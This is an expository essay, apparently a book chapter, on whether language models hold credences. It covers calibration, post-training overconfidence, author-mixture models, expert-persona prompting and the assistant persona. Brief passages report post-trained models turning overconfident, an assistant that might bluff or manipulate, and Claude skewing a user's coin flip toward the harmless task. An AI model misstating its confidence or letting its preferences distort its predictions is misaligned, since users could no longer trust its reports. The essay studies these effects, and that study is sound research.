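Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism by which pre-training could produce calibration. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a 70 percent probability on some group of questions, but is right on only 60 percent of them. It could predict text better by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely whenever its confidence is 70 percent. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its prediction error. They then assume that pre-training finds the easy improvements.

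However, the improvement is easy only if the network can work out, before it produces the first token, how its answers will be distributed. "Paris" and "It's Paris" start differently, so lowering the probability of the answer means adjusting the probabilities of several first tokens at once. If this information were available throughout the answer, a small additional circuit could provably make the adjustment. The full argument that training leads to calibration is still a conjecture.

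It may be possible to predict where a model is well calibrated without knowing the right answers. To test this, researchers trained a small add-on for five base models to produce the distribution of each model's own answers directly from the question. Where the add-on did this well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

The mechanism predicts poor calibration when a model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought), because the network often can't predict where the reasoning will lead. Reasoning did make base models miscalibrated on mathematics problems, though it improved their answers. On school mathematics, the models were unexpectedly underconfident: the most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the answers was well below 100 percent.

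These results describe a somewhat different distribution from the raw mixture, because every prompt began with five example questions and answers. Such text presumably comes more often from people who write quizzes and textbooks than from jokers. In the three-author example, this corresponds to weights that have already moved towards the informed author.

### What post-training does to calibration

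The mechanism depends on training that rewards good prediction, so it gives no reason to expect a model to be calibrated after training for another goal. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version trained further on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained to favor the answers that raters preferred, was substantially less well calibrated. Across their experiments, post-trained models were typically overconfident.

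Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives a formula that helps to explain this. When developers train a model to earn a reward r while staying close to its original distribution, the best solution is

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the old distribution. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 0.66 on a group of two-option questions and is right on 66 percent of them. If raters like familiar answers, and the favourite earns 2β more reward than the alternative, its odds grow by a factor of e², about 7.4. Its probability rises to 0.93, but the model is still right on only 66 percent of the questions.

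Researchers offer several other explanations for the overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of the problem to how post-trained models assess their own answers.

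It is less clear which stage of post-training harms calibration. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that training on example conversations causes overconfidence too, but that stage did little harm in the comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues. The harm also depends on what developers reward. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), rewarding only correct answers makes calibration worse. The paper proposes an additional reward for correct answers that agree with the model's other samples and for wrong answers that don't.

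### Calibrated and still wrong

Good calibration in base models is evidence that the mixture contains a lot of information about its own reliability. It falls short of the accuracy standard for several reasons. The simplest is that calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration in base models that answered directly. A small model that gets few trivia questions right can be as well calibrated as a large one if its answers are scattered enough.

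Calibration is also a property of a whole set of questions, so it can hide systematic errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.7. It gets 700 of the 950 ordinary questions right, but it gets all 50 questions about common misconceptions wrong. The model is still perfectly calibrated at that confidence level, because it is right on 70 percent of the whole set.

Aboulalaâ makes the more basic point that pre-training pushes a model to be calibrated about which token comes next, not about whether an assertion is true. Suppose people answer our misconception question correctly 66 percent of the time, in the training text and everywhere else. Then 0.66 is the right forecast of the text, and further training on that text would not improve it. But as a credence in the claim, 0.66 still has a Brier score of 0.116. The two kinds of calibration coincide only where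 the answers people write are reliably correct, as they mostly are in quiz books.

Nakkiran and colleagues accept this limit. They say their theory doesn't cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions, and that miscalibration there would be consistent with the theory. Their good calibration results therefore don't extend to the three-author example.

Calibrated prediction can require a model to state falsehoods. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated model states invented facts. Aboulalaâ describes this bound as roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The bound doesn't depend on the network's design or the quality of the text.

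### Coherence of an average

There is a good argument that averaging preserves coherence. Suppose each author's credences Pₐ obey the rules of probability, and define the mixture as P̄(A) = Σₐ wₐ Pₐ(A), with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Then P̄ obeys the rules as well:

- It is never negative, because it is a sum of products of numbers that are not negative.
- It gives every certain truth a value of Σₐ wₐ × 1 = 1.
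- If A and B can't both be true, then P̄(A or B) = Σₐ wₐ (Pₐ(A) + Pₐ(B)) = P̄(A) + P̄(B).

The authors can disagree to any extent without making the mixture less coherent. A folk author with a consistent but false picture of the world lowers the mixture's accuracy but not its coherence.

Averaging creates connections between claims that none of the authors accept. Suppose one author gives two unrelated claims a probability of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and both treat the claims as independent. Their probabilities for the conjunction are then 0.81 and 0.01. An equal mixture gives each claim 0.5, so independence would require 0.25 for the conjunction, but the mixture gives it 0.41. The mixture is still coherent, and in it the first claim carries information about the second because it helps to identify the author.

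However, the argument needs credences, and a base model provides assertion rates. Its distribution over text is coherent. Aboulalaâ describes it as a probability measure on strings of tokens, provided the model's texts always end. After any one question, the probabilities of "yes", "no" and everything else add up to 1. But "Is p the case?" and "Is p false?" are different prompts, and no rule of probability connects the probability of "yes" after one with the probability of "yes" after the other.

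The probabilities the mixture gives a claim and its negation can fail to sum to 1 because authors answer inconsistently. Some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Suppose that, when asked whether the true claim in our example is false, informed authors say "yes" with probability 0.02, folk authors with 0.85 and jokers with 0.9. The mixture then gives the negation a probability of 0.44, which added to the claim's 0.66 makes 1.10.

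Consistent authors don't guarantee a coherent mixture either. Suppose each author's rates for the claim and its negation add up to 1, so the rates for the negation are 0.02, 0.7 and 0.5. If the negative question is more common in text by folk authors, and this shifts the weights to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the mixture gives the negation 0.48. Its probabilities for the claim and the negation then add up to 1.14.

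Hofweber and colleagues note that if the training text is incoherent enough, a base model's credences in a claim and its negation could both exceed 50 percent. They mention related experiments in which they trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose coherence they controlled. The model's probabilities appeared to track the amount of incoherence in the text. They conclude that incoherence is not a fault in a base model, since its task is to predict people who are incoherent. Even if they are right, this doesn't help the mixture qualify as a belief.

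Evidence on paraphrases is more favourable. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of an older model, Llama 2, on 1,000 trivia questions. They drew twelve answers to each question, either all from one wording or spread over several paraphrases, and tested how well the variation among the answers predicted whether the model was right. With six wordings instead of one, the AUROC rose from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model and from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat model. Because the base model's answers to one wording were about as informative as its answers to six, Cox and colleagues infer that it generalizes well from wording to meaning.

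By their own measure, the base model is still quite sensitive to wording, though less so than the chat model. When they used two paraphrases, differences between the wordings accounted for 34 percent of the variation in the base model's answers and 38 percent in the chat model's. A model that ignored wording would have scored about 17 percent.

### How much evidence stands behind a number

Two models can also agree on a current probability but respond differently to new context. If every author in a second corpus answered the misconception question "yes" with probability 0.66, a model of that corpus would give the same 0.66 as the three-author mixture. But a scholarly paragraph wouldn't change this model's probability, because the corpus has no better-informed authors for the weights to shift to.

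Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this kind of difference. They distinguish a belief's content, which is its current prediction, from its weight, the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. Their test case is a coin of unknown bias. Someone who starts with no opinion about the bias and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

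(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 0.5 for the chance of heads. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

To measure the weight, they varied the share of heads in the old evidence, added m new tosses, varied the share of heads in those too, and looked at the model's new prediction. If a is the effect of the old share on this prediction and S is the effect of the new share, the weight is

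w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer this equals n, the number of old tosses. It also shouldn't matter whether the observer sees the tosses one by one ("H T H H ...") or reads a summary of the counts, because the order of the tosses carries no information about the coin.

Li and colleagues tested nine chat models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Sixty-four tosses counted as 20 to 53 observations when the models read the full record, and as 9 to 151 when they read the summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In one test on six of the models, the researchers picked records and summaries that had led to nearly identical estimates and added the same sixteen tosses to both. The estimates then moved apart in five of the six models. In four of those, the estimate moved more after the summary, and in the fifth it moved more after the record.

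They propose that the models keep no count of the evidence and instead estimate the amount from the text each time. Results with written reasoning give this some support. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form, and the answers followed the written count even when the model had miscounted.

An ideal mixture would have passed the test. The formula for the coin is a mixture of possible biases instead of authors, and its weights concentrate as the tosses accumulate. The models evidently don't do this calculation reliably. They were all post-trained, so base models may behave differently, but a credence of 0.66 from any language model doesn't show how easily it would change. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard applies at a single moment, so matching estimates from a record and a summary would meet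 it even if one more line of text would make them differ.

### Topic, register and uniformity

The yes-or-no format can be used for every subject, but the meaning of the result varies because the writers differ from subject to subject.

The probability a model gives the true answer can change with who writes about a subject, even if the three kinds of author answer as before. On a technical subject that few outsiders discuss, the weights might be 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, which gives the true answer a probability of 0.95. On a folk remedy that enthusiasts write about constantly, they might be 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, which gives it 0.38. A researcher who counts anything over 0.5 as belief would conclude that the model believes the truth about the technical subject and a falsehood about the remedy, when only the mix of authors differs. The researcher could set a separate threshold for each subject,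 but that requires questions with known answers in each one, and uniformity was meant to extend the test to subjects that have none.

The formula for credence has a similar weakness because it gives less weight to authors who seldom answer with a plain "yes" or "no". Suppose the informed authors in the original example hedge half the time, with replies such as "it depends on the dose", and everyone else always answers plainly. Then "yes" has a probability of 0.415 and "no" has 0.335, so the credence is 0.55 rather than 0.66. Experts probably hedge more in medicine than in geography, so the formula would understate what they know by different amounts in the two fields.

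The calibration results, however, show a real form of uniformity. Nakkiran and colleagues applied the same procedure to trivia and mathematics and found that the same base models were well calibrated on both. They suggest that a model can do this if it can both recognize the kind of question and predict its own answers. But this uniformity covers subjects where the written answers are mostly right. A researcher with a new subject would first need to know whether its written answers are mostly right, and for contested questions that is usually what we want the model to help us find out.

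### Can the output also guide the output?

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model to use its beliefs in determining "what probability distribution to output". The raw mixture is that distribution, so it can't help determine itself. It could still affect what the model writes next, because each token drawn from it becomes part of the text.

In the three-author example, the text that follows depends on which word the software draws. If it draws "yes", the informed authors' weight rises from 0.5 to 0.74, and the true answer to a question about a second misconception with the same answer rates gets a probability of 0.82. If it draws "no", their weight falls to 0.03 and the true answer to the second question gets 0.35. After the draw, the original 0.66 probability of "yes" no longer affects the text, which depends instead on the drawn word and the estimate of who would have written it. Researchers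 have some evidence of such estimates inside networks, including Andreas's classifier, which identified the kind of author from activations. But an estimate of who is writing is not a credence in the claim.

A credence should also show in decisions, but the mixture's decisions don't fit its credence. Consider a bet that wins one dollar if the claim is true and loses two if it is false, and a second bet on the same terms that the claim is false. A person with the mixture's credence of 0.66 should decline both, because each bet is worthwhile only with a credence above two-thirds in the side it backs. Suppose the model continues a story in which somebody is offered the two bets, and each kind of author writes the choice that fits their own answer rate. Informed authors bet on the claim, folk authors bet against it, and jokers decline. In 90 percent of the stories, somebody takes a bet that a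 person with the mixture's credence would refuse, because each choice follows from one kind of author's answer rate rather than the average.

Something that represents the mixture might exist earlier in the computation. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a base model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, and their small add-ons could often learn to output that distribution. Such a forecast could influence the output, but the add-on experiment shows only that the information is easy to extract, not that the model uses it. Othello-GPT's probes left the same question unanswered until researchers edited the activations. The forecast would also concern what the model is about to say, so an accurate forecast on the misconception question would still be 0.66.

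Li and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that one number guides different kinds of output. In Llama 3.1, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, a record of 64 tosses strongly affected the probability of heads as the next item in the sequence, but had almost no effect on the model's answer when they asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. Telling the model the coin's rate changed that answer but hardly affected the prediction of the next toss. A researcher who took either the answer or the next-toss probability as the model's credence would have predicted the other badly.

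Software around the model can use the mixture to guide output, for example by drawing several answers and returning the most common. Aboulalaâ describes a more general version, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the text that agrees best with the other samples. With five draws and a majority vote, the true answer to the original question would win about 78 percent of the time instead of 66. For the folk remedy, where the true answer has a probability of 0.38, voting would lower its chance of being returned to 28 percent. The software could also decline to answer when the vote was close, which is roughly how a person with a credence of 0.66 might behave. In the combined system of model and sampling software, the share of "yes" answers would then play part of the role of a belief, but the system would be acting on what people tend to write about the claim.

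## An idealized truthful author

The raw mixture gives the true answer to the misconception question a probability of only 0.66 because it averages informed people with people who repeat the misconception or joke. One remedy is to ask what a truthful expert would say instead. On this proposal, the model's credence in a claim p is

credence in p = P("yes" | question about p, ideal author)

with replies other than "yes" and "no" left out, as before.

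The proposal works best if the author is all-knowing as well as truthful. Such an author answers "yes" exactly when p is true, so the probability that they say "yes" is the probability that p is true. Predicting the author's answer would then be the same as having a credence in p. For example, this author would give a definite answer if asked whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A model with no information about which answer that is should assign "yes" a probability of 0.5, which is also the right credence that the number is even.

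If the imagined author is merely well informed, the model's probability for an answer can differ from the author's confidence in it. Suppose the evidence supports a claim to degree 0.7, and experts say "yes" to whatever they think more likely than not. A model that predicts these experts perfectly gives "yes" a probability near 1, although the experts are only 70 percent sure. The proposal therefore needs an all-knowing author, but the speakers introduced as all-knowing in texts are mostly gods, oracles and fictional computers, and researchers have tested ordinary experts instead.

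### Prompts, examples and training

The simplest way to get a model to write as a truthful author would is to describe such an author in the prompt. The model then conditions on the description, not on an author who fits it, so it gives weight to every author whose writing might contain that description. "You are a world-class physicist" could precede a real physicist's answers, but it could also appear in a novel or a parody.

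A prompt can suggest a truthful author by including reliable text rather than by stating that the author is truthful. In the three-author example, three correct answers to similar questions raise the informed authors' weight from 0.5 to about 0.95, and the probability of a correct fourth answer is also about 0.95. More examples cannot raise that probability above 0.98, the rate at which the informed authors answer correctly.

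Developers can also fine-tune the model on truthful answers, so that it answers like a truthful author under any prompt. The resulting credences belong to the fine-tuned model, so they are evidence about the original only if the training brought out something the original already contained.

### What expert prompts do to accuracy

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tested the largest version of GPT-3 on them with several prompts. The default prompt consisted of trivia questions with sensible answers. Another introduced a Professor Smith, who was told to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The researchers counted that reply as true but uninformative.

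| Prompt | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (default) | 20% | 18% | 79% |
| Professor Smith | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Answers by a conspiracy theorist | 13% | 11% | 87% |
| Blog post | 36% | 24% | 63% |
| Question alone | 29% | 23% | 71% |

The professor prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, mostly by replacing false answers with non-answers. It produced slightly fewer true and informative answers than the blog post prompt or the question alone. When the model did answer as the professor, it was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent under the default prompt. It therefore withheld answers somewhat selectively, which suggests that it had some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong.

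The comparison is slightly biased against the default prompt, because Lin and colleagues had discarded some draft questions that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly with that prompt. But GPT-3 also did much better with the professor prompt on the 380 questions they hadn't filtered. A more serious problem is that the professor prompt mentions common myths, which hints that the popular answer is wrong.

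Later tests on post-trained models found less benefit. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Across four families of models, none of the roles significantly improved accuracy compared with giving the model no role. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a brief expert description lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6 to 68.0 percent, and a long one to 66.3 percent. They suggest that the description makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts. In one of their examples, a model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematics expert.

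*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reported more favourable results from nine models on 27 tasks. Expert prompts helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The most successful prompts named a specialty chosen for the individual question. With a moderately narrow specialty, one 70-billion-parameter model improved on 37 percent of the tasks. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) points out that averages can hide such effects because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

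These later results provide little evidence about conditioning a base model, because post-trained models already answer as a fairly well-informed assistant by default, which leaves less for an expert prompt to improve. They do show that telling a model it is an expert is an unreliable way to make it more accurate.

### Training on truthful answers

No one in the training text is right about everything, so it isn't obvious how a model could learn what a generally truthful author would say. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful sources resemble one another. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model could group such sources together and expect each one to be right, even on subjects the model has never seen that source discuss.

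To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to 80 percent of the TruthfulQA questions and asked it the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent according to an automated judge, and from 32 to 58 percent according to the researchers' own ratings. Training on false answers lowered these figures to 10 and 7 percent. The questions were factually unrelated, so the model couldn't have worked out the new answers from the old ones. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, which suggests the gain didn't come from practice at answering questions.

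Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of question that the researchers had left out of training. A quarter of the training data worked as well as all of it. We would expect this if fine-tuning mainly made the model choose answers it could already produce.

The gain outside TruthfulQA was much smaller. On 83 misconception questions from another benchmark, truthfulness rose from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. One possible reason, which Joshi and colleagues mention, is that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. A model that had only learned to contradict the question would do better on new TruthfulQA questions without becoming more truthful in general.

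### Picking an author for being right

Because the idealized author is right by definition, passing a test of accuracy is no evidence that the model has accurate beliefs. Selecting an author by results can be circular in the same way. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly when they chose the best role for each question after seeing which roles got it right. But if ten people guess independently and at random on a question with four options, at least one of them will be right 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than random choice.

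Choosing one prompt for a whole set of questions is less circular, but it still favors prompts that score well by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 162 prompts on 100 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 70 percent. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 82 percent by chance. On new questions, it should score about 70 percent.

Researchers can answer the charge of circularity by choosing the author on some questions and testing on others, because an author who was merely lucky on the first set has no advantage on the second. Joshi and colleagues' results on new questions are therefore evidence that the model had learned something general. Lin and colleagues instead avoided the problem by not allowing anyone to adjust the prompts using TruthfulQA questions.

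But the model may have learned something other than truth. The answer key for the new questions usually comes from the same kind of source as the answers used to choose the author. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. An author who always reported the expert consensus would be marked correct on every question, even where the consensus was wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein list acceptance by the scientific community among the properties that could coincide with truth on any usable set of questions.

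For a stricter test, researchers could train a model only on text from before a certain date, choose the author using questions settled by then, and test that author on claims that most experts rejected at the time but later accepted. An author who reported the consensus would get all of these wrong, while one who weighed the evidence independently might get some right.

### A coherent author and an incoherent prompt

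The all-knowing author is coherent by definition, because truths can't contradict one another. But the probabilities that a prompt produces needn't be coherent, because they are still an average over every author who might fit the prompt's description, and the weights in that average can shift from one question to the next.

We can test whether a prompt has picked out an ideal author by changing the author's name or favourite colour. An ordinary author's name may be a clue to their beliefs, but all-knowing, truthful authors agree about everything, so these changes should affect none of their answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models such details without mentioning any expertise, for example by telling them "Your favorite color is green." Performance changed significantly in 14 to 59 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the largest drops were almost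 30 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical detail, because the researchers used the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task. But names and colours also lowered performance on average, and larger models were no more robust. If such details matter this much by themselves, a prompt that describes an expert probably doesn't fix a single set of beliefs either.

Instructions to be cautious create another problem. Suppose Professor Smith is asked about a claim and says "yes" 4 percent of the time, "no" 1 percent of the time and "I have no comment" otherwise. Leaving out the refusals gives a credence of 0.8 in a claim he almost never comments on. If he says "yes" 3 percent of the time and "no" 2 percent of the time when asked about the claim's negation, his credence in the negation is 0.6, and the two credences add up to 1.4. Small changes in rare replies can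 therefore produce large incoherence. Counting each refusal as a credence of 0.5 would avoid this, but it would treat him as completely ignorant even when he is 90 percent confident and declines to comment.

### One author for every field

Uniformity requires that one description of the author work for every subject. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared prompts naming an expert in the question's subject with prompts naming experts in related and unrelated subjects, such as a marine biologist answering TruthfulQA. In most tasks, the choice of expert made no significant difference. On average, each step closer to the right field added only 0.2 percentage points. It is more likely that the descriptions had little effect than that any description of an expert is enough to elicit a generally truthful author, because simple descriptions such as "an expert in math" were also not significantly better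 on average than no description.

When expert prompts had an effect, it varied by subject. They helped or did no harm in history for all nine models, but harmed or failed to help in physics and engineering. Hu and colleagues found that, for two models trained on written reasoning, every persona improved performance in reasoning, coding and science, whatever the persona's field. They attribute this mainly to the extra text in the prompt, which seems to trigger longer reasoning.

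Fine-tuning came closer to uniformity, since training on some categories of TruthfulQA improved answers in others. Joshi and colleagues investigated what makes this possible in a small artificial experiment. They invented four arithmetic operations, gave each two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and randomly labelled one of the two as true. They trained a small network on equations by several named agents. In one version, some agents were nearly always truthful and another was nearly always untruthful. When the training data included a truthful agent's equations for only three of the operations, the network predicted that the agent would be truthful about the fourth as well.

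In the other version, each fully observed agent was truthful about a different pair of operations. The network still saw true answers for every operation, but no group of agents gave all of them. It predicted that the most truthful new agent would be wrong about the fourth operation, because the fully observed agent most like it was wrong about that operation. A description of a truthful author can therefore work across fields only if people who are right in one field recognizably resemble those who are right in another.

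Joshi and colleagues also expect that truthfulness won't generalize to contexts where the training text contains no true statements. A model trained only on medical writing from before the 1980s would probably have its truthful expert blame stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Sincere, well-informed doctors believed this at the time because they didn't yet know that bacteria cause most ulcers.

A model can work out some answers that nobody wrote down. To predict a careful person's answer to a new multiplication problem, for example, it has to do the multiplication. It might also combine what a physicist and a historian know to answer a question that neither could answer alone. The idealized author could then know more than any real author, but the extra knowledge would be limited to what the model itself could work out.

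### Does the model consult this author?

There is a good argument that predicting text rewards a model for distinguishing true claims from false ones, even if nobody trains it to be truthful. Suppose half the authors in a corpus are reliable and make true claims 90 percent of the time, while the other half do so 10 percent of the time. A model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones gives the next claim a 50 percent chance of being true. After a true claim, a model that can distinguish them should give a 90 percent chance that the author is reliable. The chance that the next claim is true is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a false claim, it is 0.18. The second model therefore predicts the text better.

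Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, observed this in a one-layer network trained on text in which true statements tended to occur together, as did false ones. The network quickly memorized individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones in its activations, and its predictions improved. The researchers also found supporting evidence in pretrained language models.

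The argument shows that a model benefits from information about which claims go together, which isn't quite the same as information about which are true. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false" in the example, the calculations would stay the same. In real text, true claims have an advantage because they also fit measurements and events, while many errors differ from person to person. But conspiracy theories and popular myths also form consistent groups, so this advantage is weakest on the subjects where we most need to distinguish what the model believes from what people say.

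Even a model that tracks the truth may not rely on an idealized author. It might represent the facts directly and use them to predict experts, liars and everyone else. The expert's answer would then be a good way for us to read the model's belief, but the model wouldn't use it to predict other people. In the arithmetic experiment, Joshi and colleagues could recover both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whichever agent it was predicting. They infer that the network computes both and selects the one that suits the agent. If so, it computes the true answer even when it predicts an untruthful agent, but it needn't use that answer for the prediction. They didn't edit the network's representation of the true answer to see what else would change.

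An experiment of that kind could test the use standard. Researchers would first find activations that match the model's predictions of what a truthful expert would say. They would then have the model write three characters' answers to a question about a true claim: an honest expert who says "yes", a well-informed liar who says "no", and someone who says "no" because they mistakenly believe the claim is false. Finally, they would edit the activations so that they represented the claim as false.

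If the model uses this representation as a belief about the world, the expert should switch to "no" and the liar to "yes", while the person with the misconception should still say "no". If only the expert's answer changed, the representation would probably be specific to predicting experts. An edit that merely made "no" more likely would also change the expert's answer, but it wouldn't make the liar say "yes". The claims would need careful selection, because *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many lie-detection probes strongly track other properties, such as how likely a response is or whether it follows instructions.

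## The assistant persona

Describing a truthful expert in a prompt does not reliably make a language model answer as one. Post-training gives developers more control, because afterwards the model plays one character, the assistant, by default. People usually mean the assistant when they ask what ChatGPT or Claude thinks. The assistant is also convenient to study, because researchers can ask it for a probability, offer it a bet or ask for its advice, and compare the answers.

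### How post-training could select a character

The persona selection model, as Marks and colleagues call their account, extends the idea of a mixture of authors to post-training. A base model can predict many characters, and it starts post-training with no settled view of what the assistant is like. The assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example pairs a prompt x with a reply y, and it acts as evidence about who would reply in that way:

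P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose careful, knowledgeable helpers start with a weight of 0.1, and each training reply is 1.5 times as likely to come from one of them as from anyone else. After 20 replies, their odds have grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, about 3,300, and their weight is above 0.99. Small differences in likelihood could give one character a privileged place in this way, even though the network can still produce others.

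The result is still a distribution over possible assistants. A helper who admits ignorance and a helper who bluffs might both fit the training examples, and the text of a conversation can make either one more likely. Marks and colleagues therefore don't claim that the assistant is a single coherent character in every context.

Some of the evidence comes from training that had unexpected side effects. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who used those names probably lived then and would have believed this. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no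 examples of Pangolin doing so. The bird experiment is more relevant to belief because training on vocabulary changed the model's answer to a factual question, even though the network presumably still contained the information that there are 50 states.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why training would adapt an existing character instead of building something new. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has. Second, nearly all the training examples are conversations in which a helpful person could have written the replies, so adjusting a character is an easy way to fit them. Neither reason is conclusive. Networks have learned superhuman chess from random starting weights without human games to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character. Marks and colleagues also cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches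 new abilities, and they expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training.

Activations provide some evidence that post-training selected an assistant persona that the base model could already produce. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In one of the models, four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the roles. In all three, the most important direction ran from roles close to the default assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. Steering the base models towards the assistant's end of this direction made them produce more helpful human characters, so at least part of this structure seems to predate post-training.

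It is less certain that the assistant accounts for everything a post-trained model does. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's unfinished message, in which the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a very harmful one. The model wrote "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88 percent of the time, and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences probably affected the post-trained model's prediction of the user's text. If we read the model's credences from its distribution, we would instead attribute to it a bizarre belief about coins.

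### What would hold the belief

Suppose a law is put to a vote after a model's training has ended. One user credibly tells the assistant that the law passed, and another user, in a separate conversation, credibly tells it that the law failed. The assistant then tells the two users different things. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what we take to hold the belief.

| Possible holder | What it is | Do the two answers conflict? |
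|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's weights, whatever text it receives | Yes |
| Instance | The model running on one conversation | No |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the service switches models partway through | No |
| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which a particular persona is active | No |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms that produce a particular persona in every conversation | Yes, but on separate branches |

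In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, which he ties to the memory thread of a conversation. The prefix "quasi" leaves open whether these are genuine beliefs. He rejects the model as the holder of these quasi-beliefs because its behaviour varies too much between contexts and it doesn't change during a conversation. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may run partly in New York and partly in Texas, and a single processor handles many conversations at once.

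Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model taking over a conversation receives the transcript but not the old model's activations. They describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it" and found a representation of "rabbit" in its activations before it started the next line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the thread would contain two minds in succession, and they prefer the instance to the thread.

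Experiments can test how much unwritten content an instance preserves, and not all the results are encouraging. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* reports a test based on twenty questions, the game that Shanahan and colleagues used as an illustration. The targets implied by the models' answers shifted from turn to turn. Although attention can carry information forward, a model may not use that information to keep a commitment.

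Beckmann and Butlin also propose the two persona-based views in the table. Long conversations can push a model away from the assistant and into a character that claims to be conscious. On the instance-persona view, one mind has then replaced another. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited only the activations stored from the model's own earlier words in such a conversation. When they asked the model who it was, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited version called itself a language model all ten times. The transcript was identical in both versions, so the model was partly relying on stored activations to determine which persona to continue.

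On the model-persona view, every conversation with the same assistant is activity of one mind. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this mind could believe both that the law passed and that it failed. They compare its conversations to branches growing from one starting point, and think it is no stranger for its beliefs to conflict between branches than for a person to believe different things at different times.

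In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the character emerges between the user and the model as each predicts the other, rather than inside the network. Two people playing Dungeons & Dragons keep their characters going in much the same way, but we can explain the game more simply by attributing minds only to the players. Keeling and Street think a conversation with a language model has no such simpler explanation, so they conclude that the character's beliefs are real patterns in the conversation. Their argument depends on interpretationism, which they don't defend. If they are right, a researcher looking inside the network could find at most the model's contribution to a belief.

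These disagreements matter less for experiments that give separate conversations the same evidence. If two instances of one model read the same patient record, they have no good reason to disagree about the patient, no matter what we take to hold the beliefs. If their answers are consistent, we can also use what one instance says to predict what another will do.

### One number behind sixteen answers

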